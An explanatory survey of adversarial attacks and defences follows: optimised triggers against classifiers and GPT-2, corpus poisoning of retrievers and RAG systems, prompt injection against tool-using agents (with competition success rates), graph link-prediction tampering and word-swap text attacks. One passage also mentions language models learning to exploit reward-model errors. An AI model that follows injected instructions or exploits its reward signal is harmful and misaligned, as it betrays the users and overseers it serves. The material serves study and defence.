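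The search requires white-box access to a model, but anyone can use the finished trigger. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express an opinion, such as "terrible", from the trigger. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

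In textual entailment, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence had an even larger effect. Three models had correctly recognised about 90% of the pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, but with the trigger they recognised less than 1%. This included a model that had not been used in the search for triggers. "Nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable. But "championship", which is not a negation, also brought all three models below 1%. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset, so the models had probably learned to treat it as a sign of contradiction.

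For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues hid a false answer inside the trigger and put the trigger in front of the paragraph. BiDAF gave exactly that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such as "where?", the attack succeeded on at least 96% of them, so the model was evidently selecting any phrase of the right type. The 72% success rate for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a different model and a shortened trigger, and the researchers had queried that model to decide which words to remove. Against the same model, the original trigger succeeded on 49.7% of "why" questions.

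Triggers also work on models that write text. A six-token trigger made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples. It had the same effect in 58% of samples from a version three times as large.

Most of these triggers make no sense, so a reader would notice them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to a search that updates each word separately, and notes that later methods generate the whole phrase together.

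### Why one passage can match many queries

Many search systems now compare meanings instead of keywords. A model called a retriever computes an embedding for each passage in a collection and for the user's query, and the system returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. An attacker who can add a page to the collection, for example by editing a wiki, can try to make it rank highly. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. It leaves the model's training data unchanged, unlike the attacks on training graphs.

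Suppose the attacker wants a passage with embedding $p$ to rank highly for $n$ queries with embeddings $q_1, \dots, q_n$. The average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot p \;=\; \bar q \cdot p ,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the query embeddings. The attacker therefore needs only one passage that points in the direction of $\bar q$, however many queries there are.

How well this works depends on how similar the queries are to one another. If all the query embeddings have length 1 and every two of them have similarity $\rho$, a passage in the direction of $\bar q$ has a similarity to each query of

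$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\rho} \quad \text{for large } n .$$

Queries about one film might have a similarity of 0.64 to one another, so the planted passage would score 0.8 on all of them. If genuine passages score 0.75 on the queries they answer, the planted passage would rank first for every query. For queries on unrelated subjects, with a similarity of 0.04 to one another, it would score only 0.2.

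Some retrievers also favor long embeddings because they rank passages by the dot product, which doubles when the embedding doubles in length. Cosine similarity ignores length. The passage that scored 0.2 would score 1.0 and beat the genuine ones if its embedding were five times as long as theirs.

Researchers use the term "hubs" for items that happen to be close to many queries. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made one deliberately by altering an image. The altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, while the most frequent natural hub came first for 102. To do the same with text, an attacker has to find actual words whose embedding points in the right direction.

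### How many planted passages it takes

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for such words with a method based on HotFlip. To cover varied questions, they grouped questions with similar embeddings and wrote one passage for each group. They tested the passages in a collection of 2.6 million, using questions they had not used in the search.

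The results depended heavily on the retriever. Against Contriever, a single planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of questions. Against the other four main retrievers, a single passage did so for at most 1%. With 500 planted passages, at least one appeared in the top 20 for at least 50% of questions against every retriever.

These passages were mostly nonsense. When Zhong and colleagues began each one with a fixed false claim, ten passages still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions put to Contriever. The passages rarely worked on other retrievers, with success rates below 0.5% between similar models and zero between different families. They also had no effect on ordinary keyword search.

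Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, used a stronger search and concentrated on queries about a single topic, as someone promoting a product would. They added ten passages to a collection of 8.8 million, each containing the attacker's message followed by 100 optimised tokens. For six of the nine retrievers, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for, on average, more than half of the unseen queries on the topic. Queries on mixed subjects were much harder to attack, as the formula suggests. With 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them on most retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that related search methods can also find prompts that make a language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

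They also advertised an invented phone brand. Ten ordinary advertisements never reached the top ten results for unseen queries from people shopping for a phone, but ten optimised ones reached it for 76.2% of those queries. The iPhone, which about 115,000 passages mention, appeared in the top ten for a similar share.

### From search results to answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out that a planted document must first be retrieved and then influence the model's answer. In a test on the Harry Potter books, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages were among the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, but turned only 35% of the answers against Harry.

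In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker chooses the target questions and false answers in advance. With five planted texts per question, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that this attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Its attack, like the one in *ToxicRAG*, uses a single planted text per question.

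| Study | Target | Planted passages | Share of collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Mixed questions, Contriever | 1 | 0.00004% | In top 20 for 84.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Mixed questions, all five main retrievers | 500 | 0.02% | In top 20 for at least 50% |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | One topic | 10 | 0.0001% | In top 10 for over 50%, on six of nine retrievers |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Mixed queries | 100 | 0.001% | In top 10 for 5–20%, on most retrievers |
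| *PoisonedRAG* | Known questions | 5 per question | 0.0002% per question | Attacker's answer for 97% |

A planted passage competes only with passages that match the same query, so the size of the collection matters less than these percentages would lead one to think. Millions of documents about other subjects do not make the passage harder to retrieve.

An attacker doesn't need to optimise anything when nobody else has written about the subject. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his website about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented him as a champion. Hardly anyone searches for that topic, so his page had little competition.

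### Prompt injection

Germain's page contained a false claim, but a page can also contain instructions for the language model that reads it. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text it is supposed to treat as data. The attacker needs no access to the system. A job applicant, for example, could hide an instruction in a CV, knowing that an employer will screen it with a language model.

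Such attacks work because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text together, as one sequence of tokens. A programmer can make a database treat a piece of text strictly as data, but a language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He therefore warns that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He advises them to limit the damage that a misled model can do, and not to use a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

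Prompt injection differs from an adversarial example because it depends on the meaning of the injected text. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is meaningless as a comment on a film, and it lowers the classifier's score only because of the model's learned parameters. An injected instruction works because the model interprets it correctly and then follows it, even though the person who wrote it has no authority over the model. The attacker can therefore often reword the instruction and the attack will still work, whereas changing one word of an optimised trigger may make it fail.

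An adversarial example starts from an original input, and the attacker tries to stay close to it. But someone who emails a company's AI assistant can write the whole message, so there is no original to stay close to. The attacker may still want to hide the attack, though often only from the user, who may see only the assistant's reply.

An attacker can also combine the two methods in one document, using optimised tokens to get it retrieved and a plain instruction to tell the model what to do.

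### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 models available in late 2025. The models acted as agents that could, for example, run code or change a user's files. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

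Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates count every draft and average over participants of very different skill, so an expert might do better.

A low success rate per attempt also offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. In the competition, participants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

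Many attacks also worked on several models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An instruction in plain language can work on any model that has learned to follow instructions. The optimised passages of Zhong and colleagues hardly transferred, probably because they depended on one model's embeddings.

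*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, reports higher rates of compromise than the competition. A language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Attacks also made agents worse at their intended tasks. GPT-4o-mini's success rate, as assessed by the judge, fell from 77.5% to 62.6%. The tasks and attacks differ from the competition's, and the models include older, smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so the higher rates don't show that agents have become easier to attack.

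## Whether the altered input still deserves the original answer

An attack exposes a model error only if the original answer is still correct for the altered input. This is easy to check by comparing two pictures, but hard to check by comparing two versions of a network of 4,000 people. In text, changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore limit the changes and assume that the original answer stays correct within those limits, though this assumption is often doubtful for networks and text.

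### Counting changed links

The most common limit on network attacks is a budget for the number of links added and removed. Chen and colleagues warn that a very large budget would make an attack on link prediction pointless, because the attacker could replace the target's whole neighbourhood. They regard changes as unnoticeable if they number far fewer than the target's link degree, which is the number of other links at its two ends. However, the budget of their gradient attack, IGA, equals the full link degree, which is enough to change all of those links.

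The table shows how many changes IGA made per target when it attacked the auto-encoder and could alter any link. Each failed attempt counts as its full budget of changes.

| Network | Links | Changes per target | Share of all links | Share of average link degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | 2,472 | 8 | 0.33% | 77% |
| Yeast proteins | 11,693 | 47 | 0.40% | 79% |
| Facebook | 88,234 | 135 | 0.15% | 71% |

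On Facebook, 135 changes equal only 0.15% of all links, but about 70% of the links that touch an average pair. The first percentage is small mainly because the network is large. Adding another million people with no connection to the target would shrink it further, although the target's surroundings would have changed just as much.

Chen and colleagues give a ratio of less than 35% for the yeast and Facebook networks, but this is an average over eight predictors. The other seven were easier to fool than the auto-encoder. On the other hand, counting failed attempts at their full budget overstates how many changes the successful ones needed. If the failed attempts on Facebook had the average budget of about 190, the successful ones made about 86 changes each. The real number is probably lower, because links between well-connected people have larger budgets and were harder to hide.

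Counting changed links also gives every link equal weight. Ana can hide her tie with Ben from every local index by deleting only three links, while nine changes among strangers elsewhere in the network would leave Ana and Ben's scores unchanged.

### The degree test

In their attacks on SEAL, Lin and colleagues add a second limit, which compares the numbers of friends people have before and after the attack. In many networks these numbers roughly follow a power law, meaning that the share of people with $d$ friends is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. Let $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ be the log-likelihoods of the original and altered friend counts, each with its own best-fitting exponent $\alpha$, and let $\ell_c$ be the log-likelihood of both lists together with one shared exponent. The test statistic is

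$$\Lambda = 2(\ell_0 + \ell_1 - \ell_c) .$$

$\Lambda$ is zero if the same power-law exponent best fits the friend counts in both the original and altered networks, and it grows as the two networks' best-fitting exponents move apart. The attack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ is below 0.004. This is strict, since two separate random samples from the same power law would exceed it about 95% of the time. An altered network can still pass because nearly everyone in it has the same number of friends as before.

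But the test uses only the friend counts, not who is friends with whom. Suppose P and Q are friends with each other, and neither knows Ana, Ben or C. If the owner of the data replaces the links Ana–C and P–Q with Ana–Q and P–C, all four people keep the same number of friends, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. Yet Ana and Ben no longer share C as a friend. Similar swaps for D and E would reduce Ana and Ben's common neighbours score from three to zero, and the test would not detect the change.

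Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that repeated swaps of this kind can rewire an entire network without changing anyone's friend count. If each new friend has as many friends as the old one, the swaps also preserve the tendency of well-connected people to know each other. Other researchers have proposed this tendency as a measure of how noticeable an attack is.

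The test can also reject harmless changes. A few hundred new friendships in a distant part of the network might shift the exponent without affecting Ana and Ben. Also, not every real network follows a power law, as Gosch and colleagues note.

Lin and colleagues' pseudocode also applies the test more loosely than their formula, because the pseudocode compares the altered network with the version just before the latest change instead of with the original. Since $\Lambda$ grows roughly with the square of the shift in the exponent, ten equal steps in the same direction that each score 0.001 would together score about 0.1, which is 25 times the limit.

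Even a perfect version of either limit would only make tampering harder to notice. Whether the original answer is still correct depends on what the model is supposed to predict.

### Hidden friendships and future ones

When the task is to find a hidden friendship, "linked" remains the correct answer even if the attacker uses the whole budget, because hiding a friendship doesn't end it. A larger attack takes Ana more effort and may attract attention, but it is just as valid an adversarial example.

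Predicting a future friendship is different because changing the network may affect whether the friendship forms. Lin and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people with more shared neighbours are more likely to be connected, so they add shared neighbours to create false links. If shared friends do make a friendship more likely, a model that raises its prediction after such an attack may be right.

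Suppose a site estimates how likely two students, Mia and Noah, are to become friends within a year. If Mia gets to know five of Noah's friends, one of them may well introduce her to him, so a higher estimate is reasonable. If Mia instead creates five fake accounts and Noah accepts their requests, the new links won't lead to an introduction, and the estimate should stay about the same. Both cases add five shared neighbours, so a limit on changes to the network's structure can't distinguish the real links from the fake ones.

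Experiments on stored data can't settle the question either. Lin and colleagues count a link as absent if the dataset doesn't record one between two people, and editing a copy of the dataset doesn't affect whether those people become friends. The recorded answer therefore stays "no link" whatever the attack does. To find out whether the new prediction was wrong, researchers would have to change real connections and wait to see who became friends.

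### When the best guess changes

Gosch and colleagues measured how often permitted changes alter the right answer in node classification, not link prediction. They used synthetic networks so that they would know exactly how the data was generated. Each network has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes in the same class have a 0.63% chance of a link, compared with 0.15% for nodes in different classes, so a typical node has about three links to its own class and one to the other. Each node also has a list of features, drawn at random around the average for its class.

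These probabilities let us calculate the most likely class of any node. If the classes are A and B, a link to a node in A is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely for a node in A as for a node in B. If a node has three neighbours in A and one in B, the links favour A by $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1. Two new links to nodes in B make the odds even, and a third makes B 4.2 times as likely as A. The node's features can add to this evidence or offset it.

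Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the test node's most likely class changed. The columns differ in how accurately one could identify a node's class from its features alone.

| Links added | Features 51% accurate | 68% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
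| As many as the node had | 75.7% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node had | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When the features were moderately useful, an attacker allowed to add as many links as a node already had could change the most likely class of more than half the nodes. Many attacks allow this many added links. The problem largely disappears when the features are so informative that the links hardly matter.

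The added links change the best guess about a node's class, though Gosch and colleagues describe this as a change in the true class. Their procedure assigns each node a class before it creates any links, so links added later can't alter that class. Similarly, a paper about genetics is still about genetics after someone adds false citations to a database. The results are better understood as a limit on how well any model can be expected to do. With these attack budgets, even the best possible model would often be wrong if it treated the altered network as genuine.

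The same distinction applies to Ana and Ben. If Ana removes every visible sign of their friendship, the best guess from the remaining data may be that they aren't friends. That guess is wrong, so her attack has worked, but the error doesn't show that the model is badly designed. Some of IGA's successes on Facebook may be of this kind, since it changed so many of the links around its targets. Counting them would require knowing how Facebook friendships form, which is much harder to establish than the rules of a synthetic network.

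### Robust for the wrong reason

Gosch and colleagues also looked for the opposite fault, which they call over-robustness. A model is over-robust if it keeps its original answer after the most likely class has changed. A model that ignores links altogether is an extreme example. No change to the links can fool it, so it gets a perfect score for robustness, but it also misses all the information in the links.

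The study counted how many changes each model withstood, and how much of that apparent robustness came after the best guess at the node's label had changed. For a graph convolutional network, with features that were 59% accurate on their own, this share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack, a much stronger one. Both attacks could change up to as many links as the node already had. When an attack was strong enough, ranking models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as ranking them only on changes that preserved the best guess, but under weak attacks the order could differ.

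On a real citation network, a graph convolutional network's answers for papers with only one link typically stayed the same after more than ten links were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant answers are over-robust, but they can't confirm this without knowing the best guess. Tramèr and colleagues had described a similar fault in image classifiers, using people to judge when an image's content had changed.

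### Automatic limits on text

People can read an altered sentence and decide whether it still means the same thing, but an attack that tries thousands of versions needs an automatic check. Attacks such as TextFooler compare embeddings of the words and sentences before and after a change, usually by the cosine similarity of the two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

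which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An attack can also run a grammar checker and reject any change that introduces an error.

Inputs with similar meanings usually have the same correct answer, but not always. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that classifies passages as modern or early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning of a sentence but can change its correct label.

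A more common problem is that the limits are too loose. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.5. In one film review, it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They argue that this is better than asking how similar two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They set 4, "agree", as the minimum for a valid attack. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.70.

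A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges shown a mixture of real one-sentence reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Success under stricter limits

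Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits. Based on further human ratings, they required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and they added the grammar checker. All the attacks in the table targeted BERT. The last two rows cover textual entailment tasks, which had no human ratings.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits |
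|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word limit made the most difference. On the one-sentence reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence limit raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. Looser limits also explain why TextFooler had appeared more successful than the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, the genetic search did slightly better, though it needed far more queries.

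Some of the attacks that no longer succeeded may have been valid, because a similarity threshold also rejects some good substitutes. The attack could only swap words, so a complete rewording might have fooled BERT without changing the meaning. Some of the remaining successes are clearly model errors. One review began "Skip the film" and recommended buying the soundtrack instead. BERT classified it as negative, but switched to positive when the attack changed "film" to "films".

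### What readers made of nine attacks

A lower rating for meaning doesn't always imply a different label. "The acting is dreadful" and "the acting is dull" differ in meaning, but both are negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine word-based attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table includes six of the attacks. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, use a language model to suggest words.

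| Text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the originals. But readers also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

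Individual attacks differed widely from that average. Readers labelled TextFooler's reviews almost as accurately as unaltered ones, so most of its successes in this test were probably real model errors, even though many readers noticed something odd. With BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing, which suggests that the substitutes often fitted the sentence but changed the opinion.

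The suspicion rates are probably higher than they would be outside the study. Participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, and in this part of the questionnaire half the texts were altered. The researchers also chose examples evenly across different numbers of changed words, up to 40% of the text, so heavily edited reviews may be more common in the study than in an attack's normal output. This matters for suspicion, which rose with the number of changes, but not for the labels, which it did not measurably affect.

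### Does anyone have to be fooled?

This suspicion may not matter to a spammer. An advertisement for cheap pills works if readers can tell what is for sale and how to buy it, even if the spelling is strange. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone alters a document to distribute it illegally. The people who download it know about the alterations and don't mind, as long as they can read it.

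The limits that Morris and colleagues propose are too strict for a spammer trying to evade a filter. A message can still be spam, and should still be classified as spam, even when its sentence similarity to the original falls well below 0.98. Misspellings suit this attacker because readers notice them but can still understand the message, whereas a smooth synonym swap may change the meaning without readers noticing.

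Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree about spam, arguing that spam, phishing and fake news all have to convince a person after passing the filter, so text that seems computer-generated is little threat. This argument is more persuasive for phishing, where an email that claims to come from a bank has to look genuine, than for spam whose sender needs only a few replies. In their own study, about 40% of the altered texts passed as human writing, compared with 79% of the originals. If a filter would have blocked every original message, a spammer would still benefit from a version that gets through and convinces half as many readers.

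## Defences and how well they hold

A defender can train a model on attacked inputs, clean or reject suspicious inputs before the model uses them, or prove that certain changes can't alter the model's answer. Researchers have tried all of these on both networks and text, but most of the network tests concern node classification, so there is little evidence of how well the defences work for link prediction.

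### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat x \in \Phi(x)} J\big(f_\theta(\hat x), y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from earlier, solved for each training example $x$ with label $y$. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce the resulting loss. Solving the inner part exactly usually takes too long, so developers use a quick attack instead. They have to rerun it throughout training because each adjustment to the model can open up new weaknesses. If the attack takes ten forward and backward passes, training takes about eleven times as long. Alzantot and co-workers added a fixed set of altered reviews to the training data rather than rerunning the attack, which may be why their retrained model was no harder to attack.

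For networks, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?*, also made the adversarial changes only once, before training. For each node in the training set, they ran an attack on the clean network to find one link to add or remove. They then made all these changes together and trained a graph neural network on the result. In node classification, this protected the model much better than an older method that drops random links during training.

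For link prediction, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, studied only the inner part of the problem. Their model places linked nodes close together and calculates the probability of each link from the distances. They flip one link, retrain the model and measure how much all the predictions have moved. If $p$ is the probability of a link before the flip and $q$ the probability afterwards, the effect of flipping the link between $i$ and $j$ is

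$$s(i,j) = \sum \left[\, p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \right],$$

where the sum covers all pairs of nodes. A prediction that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 to the total, and one that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.51.

On a network of 1,222 political blogs, retraining took 45 seconds, so testing all 746,031 pairs one after another would take more than a year. Chen, Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from gradients. The first-order estimate that HotFlip and IGA use doesn't work here. The sum is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero. The second-order term gives

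$$s(i,j) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_{ij}}\right)^2 .$$

This takes about a millisecond per pair, or 15 minutes for the whole blog network. On five networks, it ranked the pairs in almost the same order as full retraining, scoring at least 0.97 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking.

In a network of books about US politics, where links join books that the same customers bought, the most damaging flips all involved books from different political camps. Deleting links between popular books in the same camp did the least damage, because those books had many other links.

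These results help an analyst decide which links to verify first, but they don't make the model more robust. Chen, Kang and colleagues leave that to future work, suggesting that the estimate could be used as a penalty during training. The measure adds up changes across the whole network, so it could miss an attack on a single tie. If Ana and Ben belong to the same close circle, deleting their shared friendships might barely change the total while hiding the tie the analyst is looking for.

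### Models that score texts

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested adversarial training more broadly on text in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers; rerankers, which read the query and each passage together to improve the order of the results; and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. For all three, an attack clearly succeeds when an irrelevant passage or a bad answer outscores a good one.

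Their training adds a penalty whenever an altered text $\hat x$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(\hat x) - s(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is now the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If an edit raises a passage's score from 0.70 to 0.80, the penalty is $0.01w$. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty.

The researchers trained the model on texts altered with typos, simple word edits and HotFlip swaps, and on texts with unrelated sentences or the query itself inserted. They also trained it with small changes to the embeddings. The table compares ordinary training with all these methods combined, giving the success rates of four attacks and then the model's performance without an attack.

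| Model | Typos and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Unrelated sentence | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7% → 93.5% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 31.2% → 10.4% | 57.0 → 57.7 |
| Reranker | 94.2% → 80.8% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 61.5 → 62.4 |
| Reward model | 93.3% → 62.7% | 95.3% → 64.7% | 99.3% → 97.0% | 2.3% → 0.03% | 63.3 → 62.9 |

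Most of the edit attacks still succeeded, partly because they had a very large budget of 512 steps with 256 candidates at each step. The combined training did slow them down. If each failed attack is counted as 512 steps, typo attacks on the retriever went from an average of 63 steps to 163, and HotFlip attacks on the reward model went from 94 to 272. HotFlip still needed only 24 steps against the retriever, up from 16. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget would have made the models look more robust than they are.

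Training against edits gave little protection against inserted sentences, and sometimes made the reranker more vulnerable to them. After training on typos, the reranker gave a higher score to 23.0% of the passages with an unrelated sentence inserted, up from 21.1%. Training on insertions cut that rate to 0.2% but made HotFlip attacks easier, reducing the average number of steps they needed from 62 to 52. A developer therefore has to anticipate the kinds of attack the model will face. The insertion rates are averages over sentences drawn at random, so an attacker who tried many sentences and kept the best one would succeed more often.

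The training slightly improved the ordinary performance of the retriever and the reranker but lowered the reward model's by 0.4 points. This differs from the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Altered texts may act as extra training data, since they force the model to rely less on particular words.

Robustness matters for a reward model even when nobody attacks it. Developers use it to train a language model, which can learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the more robust reward model and compared it with a version trained with the ordinary one. A language model used as judge rated the first model's answers better in 46% of comparisons and worse in 40%, with the rest tied. The gain is statistically significant but small.

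### Removing links and correcting spelling

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so a defender may prefer to repair the input. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a 2026 overview, describes defences that learn a corrected version of the input network together with the model, and others that give less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, where attacks tend to concentrate.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple defence called Jaccard-GCN, which compares the features of every two linked nodes and deletes the link if their Jaccard similarity is below a threshold. If two members of a site list ten interests each and share one, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05, and the filter might remove their link. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the neural network, at each round of convolution. SVD-GCN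 ignores the features and keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, because an earlier attack had mostly disturbed the weaker ones.

These methods suit node classification, where many attacks add links between nodes of different classes. They are less suited to finding a hidden friendship. Ana hides her tie with Ben by deleting links, and a filter that only removes links can't restore them. It may even help her by removing a real friendship between two people with different interests. A filter is more likely to work against fake accounts like Sammy's, but Sammy writes those accounts' profiles and can give them the same interests as the people they follow.

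Spelling correction is a defence against attacks that add typos to text. Pruthi and co-workers, whose typo attack halved BERT's accuracy, proposed placing a model that recognises misspelled words in front of the classifier. If this model turns "draedful" back into "dreadful", the classifier receives the original sentence and the attack has no effect.

Spelling correction is harder when a typo is equally close to several words, as "loral" is to "local" and "moral". An attacker who can test the corrector will look for typos that it changes into the wrong word. Spelling correction also can't help against word swaps such as TextFooler's, because the substituted words are spelled correctly.

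### Looking for replaced words

Word swaps often leave a sentence slightly odd, and Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use this to detect them. Their method relies on ELECTRA, a language model whose training included replaced token detection. During that training, a second model replaced some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learned to tell which ones. RTD-Guard uses it without further training, in four steps:

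1. ELECTRA estimates, for each token, the probability that someone has replaced it.
2. RTD-Guard covers the five most suspicious tokens with a placeholder.
3. It sends both the received text and the covered version to the classifier.
4. It squares the change in the classifier's confidence in its first answer, and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, an attack on a news story about an email scam changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. After RTD-Guard covered the suspicious words, the classifier gave science and technology a probability of 0.96, which left at most 0.04 for world news. Confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the square of that, 0.25, is well above the threshold. Covering the oddest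 words in a normal text usually makes little difference, because they tend to be names or rare terms that don't determine the label.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on news stories, film reviews and restaurant reviews, against four word-swapping attacks on BERT. Its AUC, here the probability that an attacked text scores higher than a normal one, was between 0.965 and 0.989. The method needs no access to the classifier's parameters and no examples of attacks. Checking 2,444 news stories took 35 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for classifying them without a check.

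A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. RTD-Guard caught 96% to 100% of attacked texts at a threshold that flagged 10% of normal ones. Suppose a site receives 100,000 reviews, of which 100 have been altered. At that threshold, the detector might catch 98 of the altered reviews, but it would also flag 9,990 normal ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The site could send flagged reviews to a moderator but could hardly delete them automatically.

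The method also needs a version of ELECTRA for the language of the text. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on typos or inserted sentences, and they hope to extend the idea to prompt injection.

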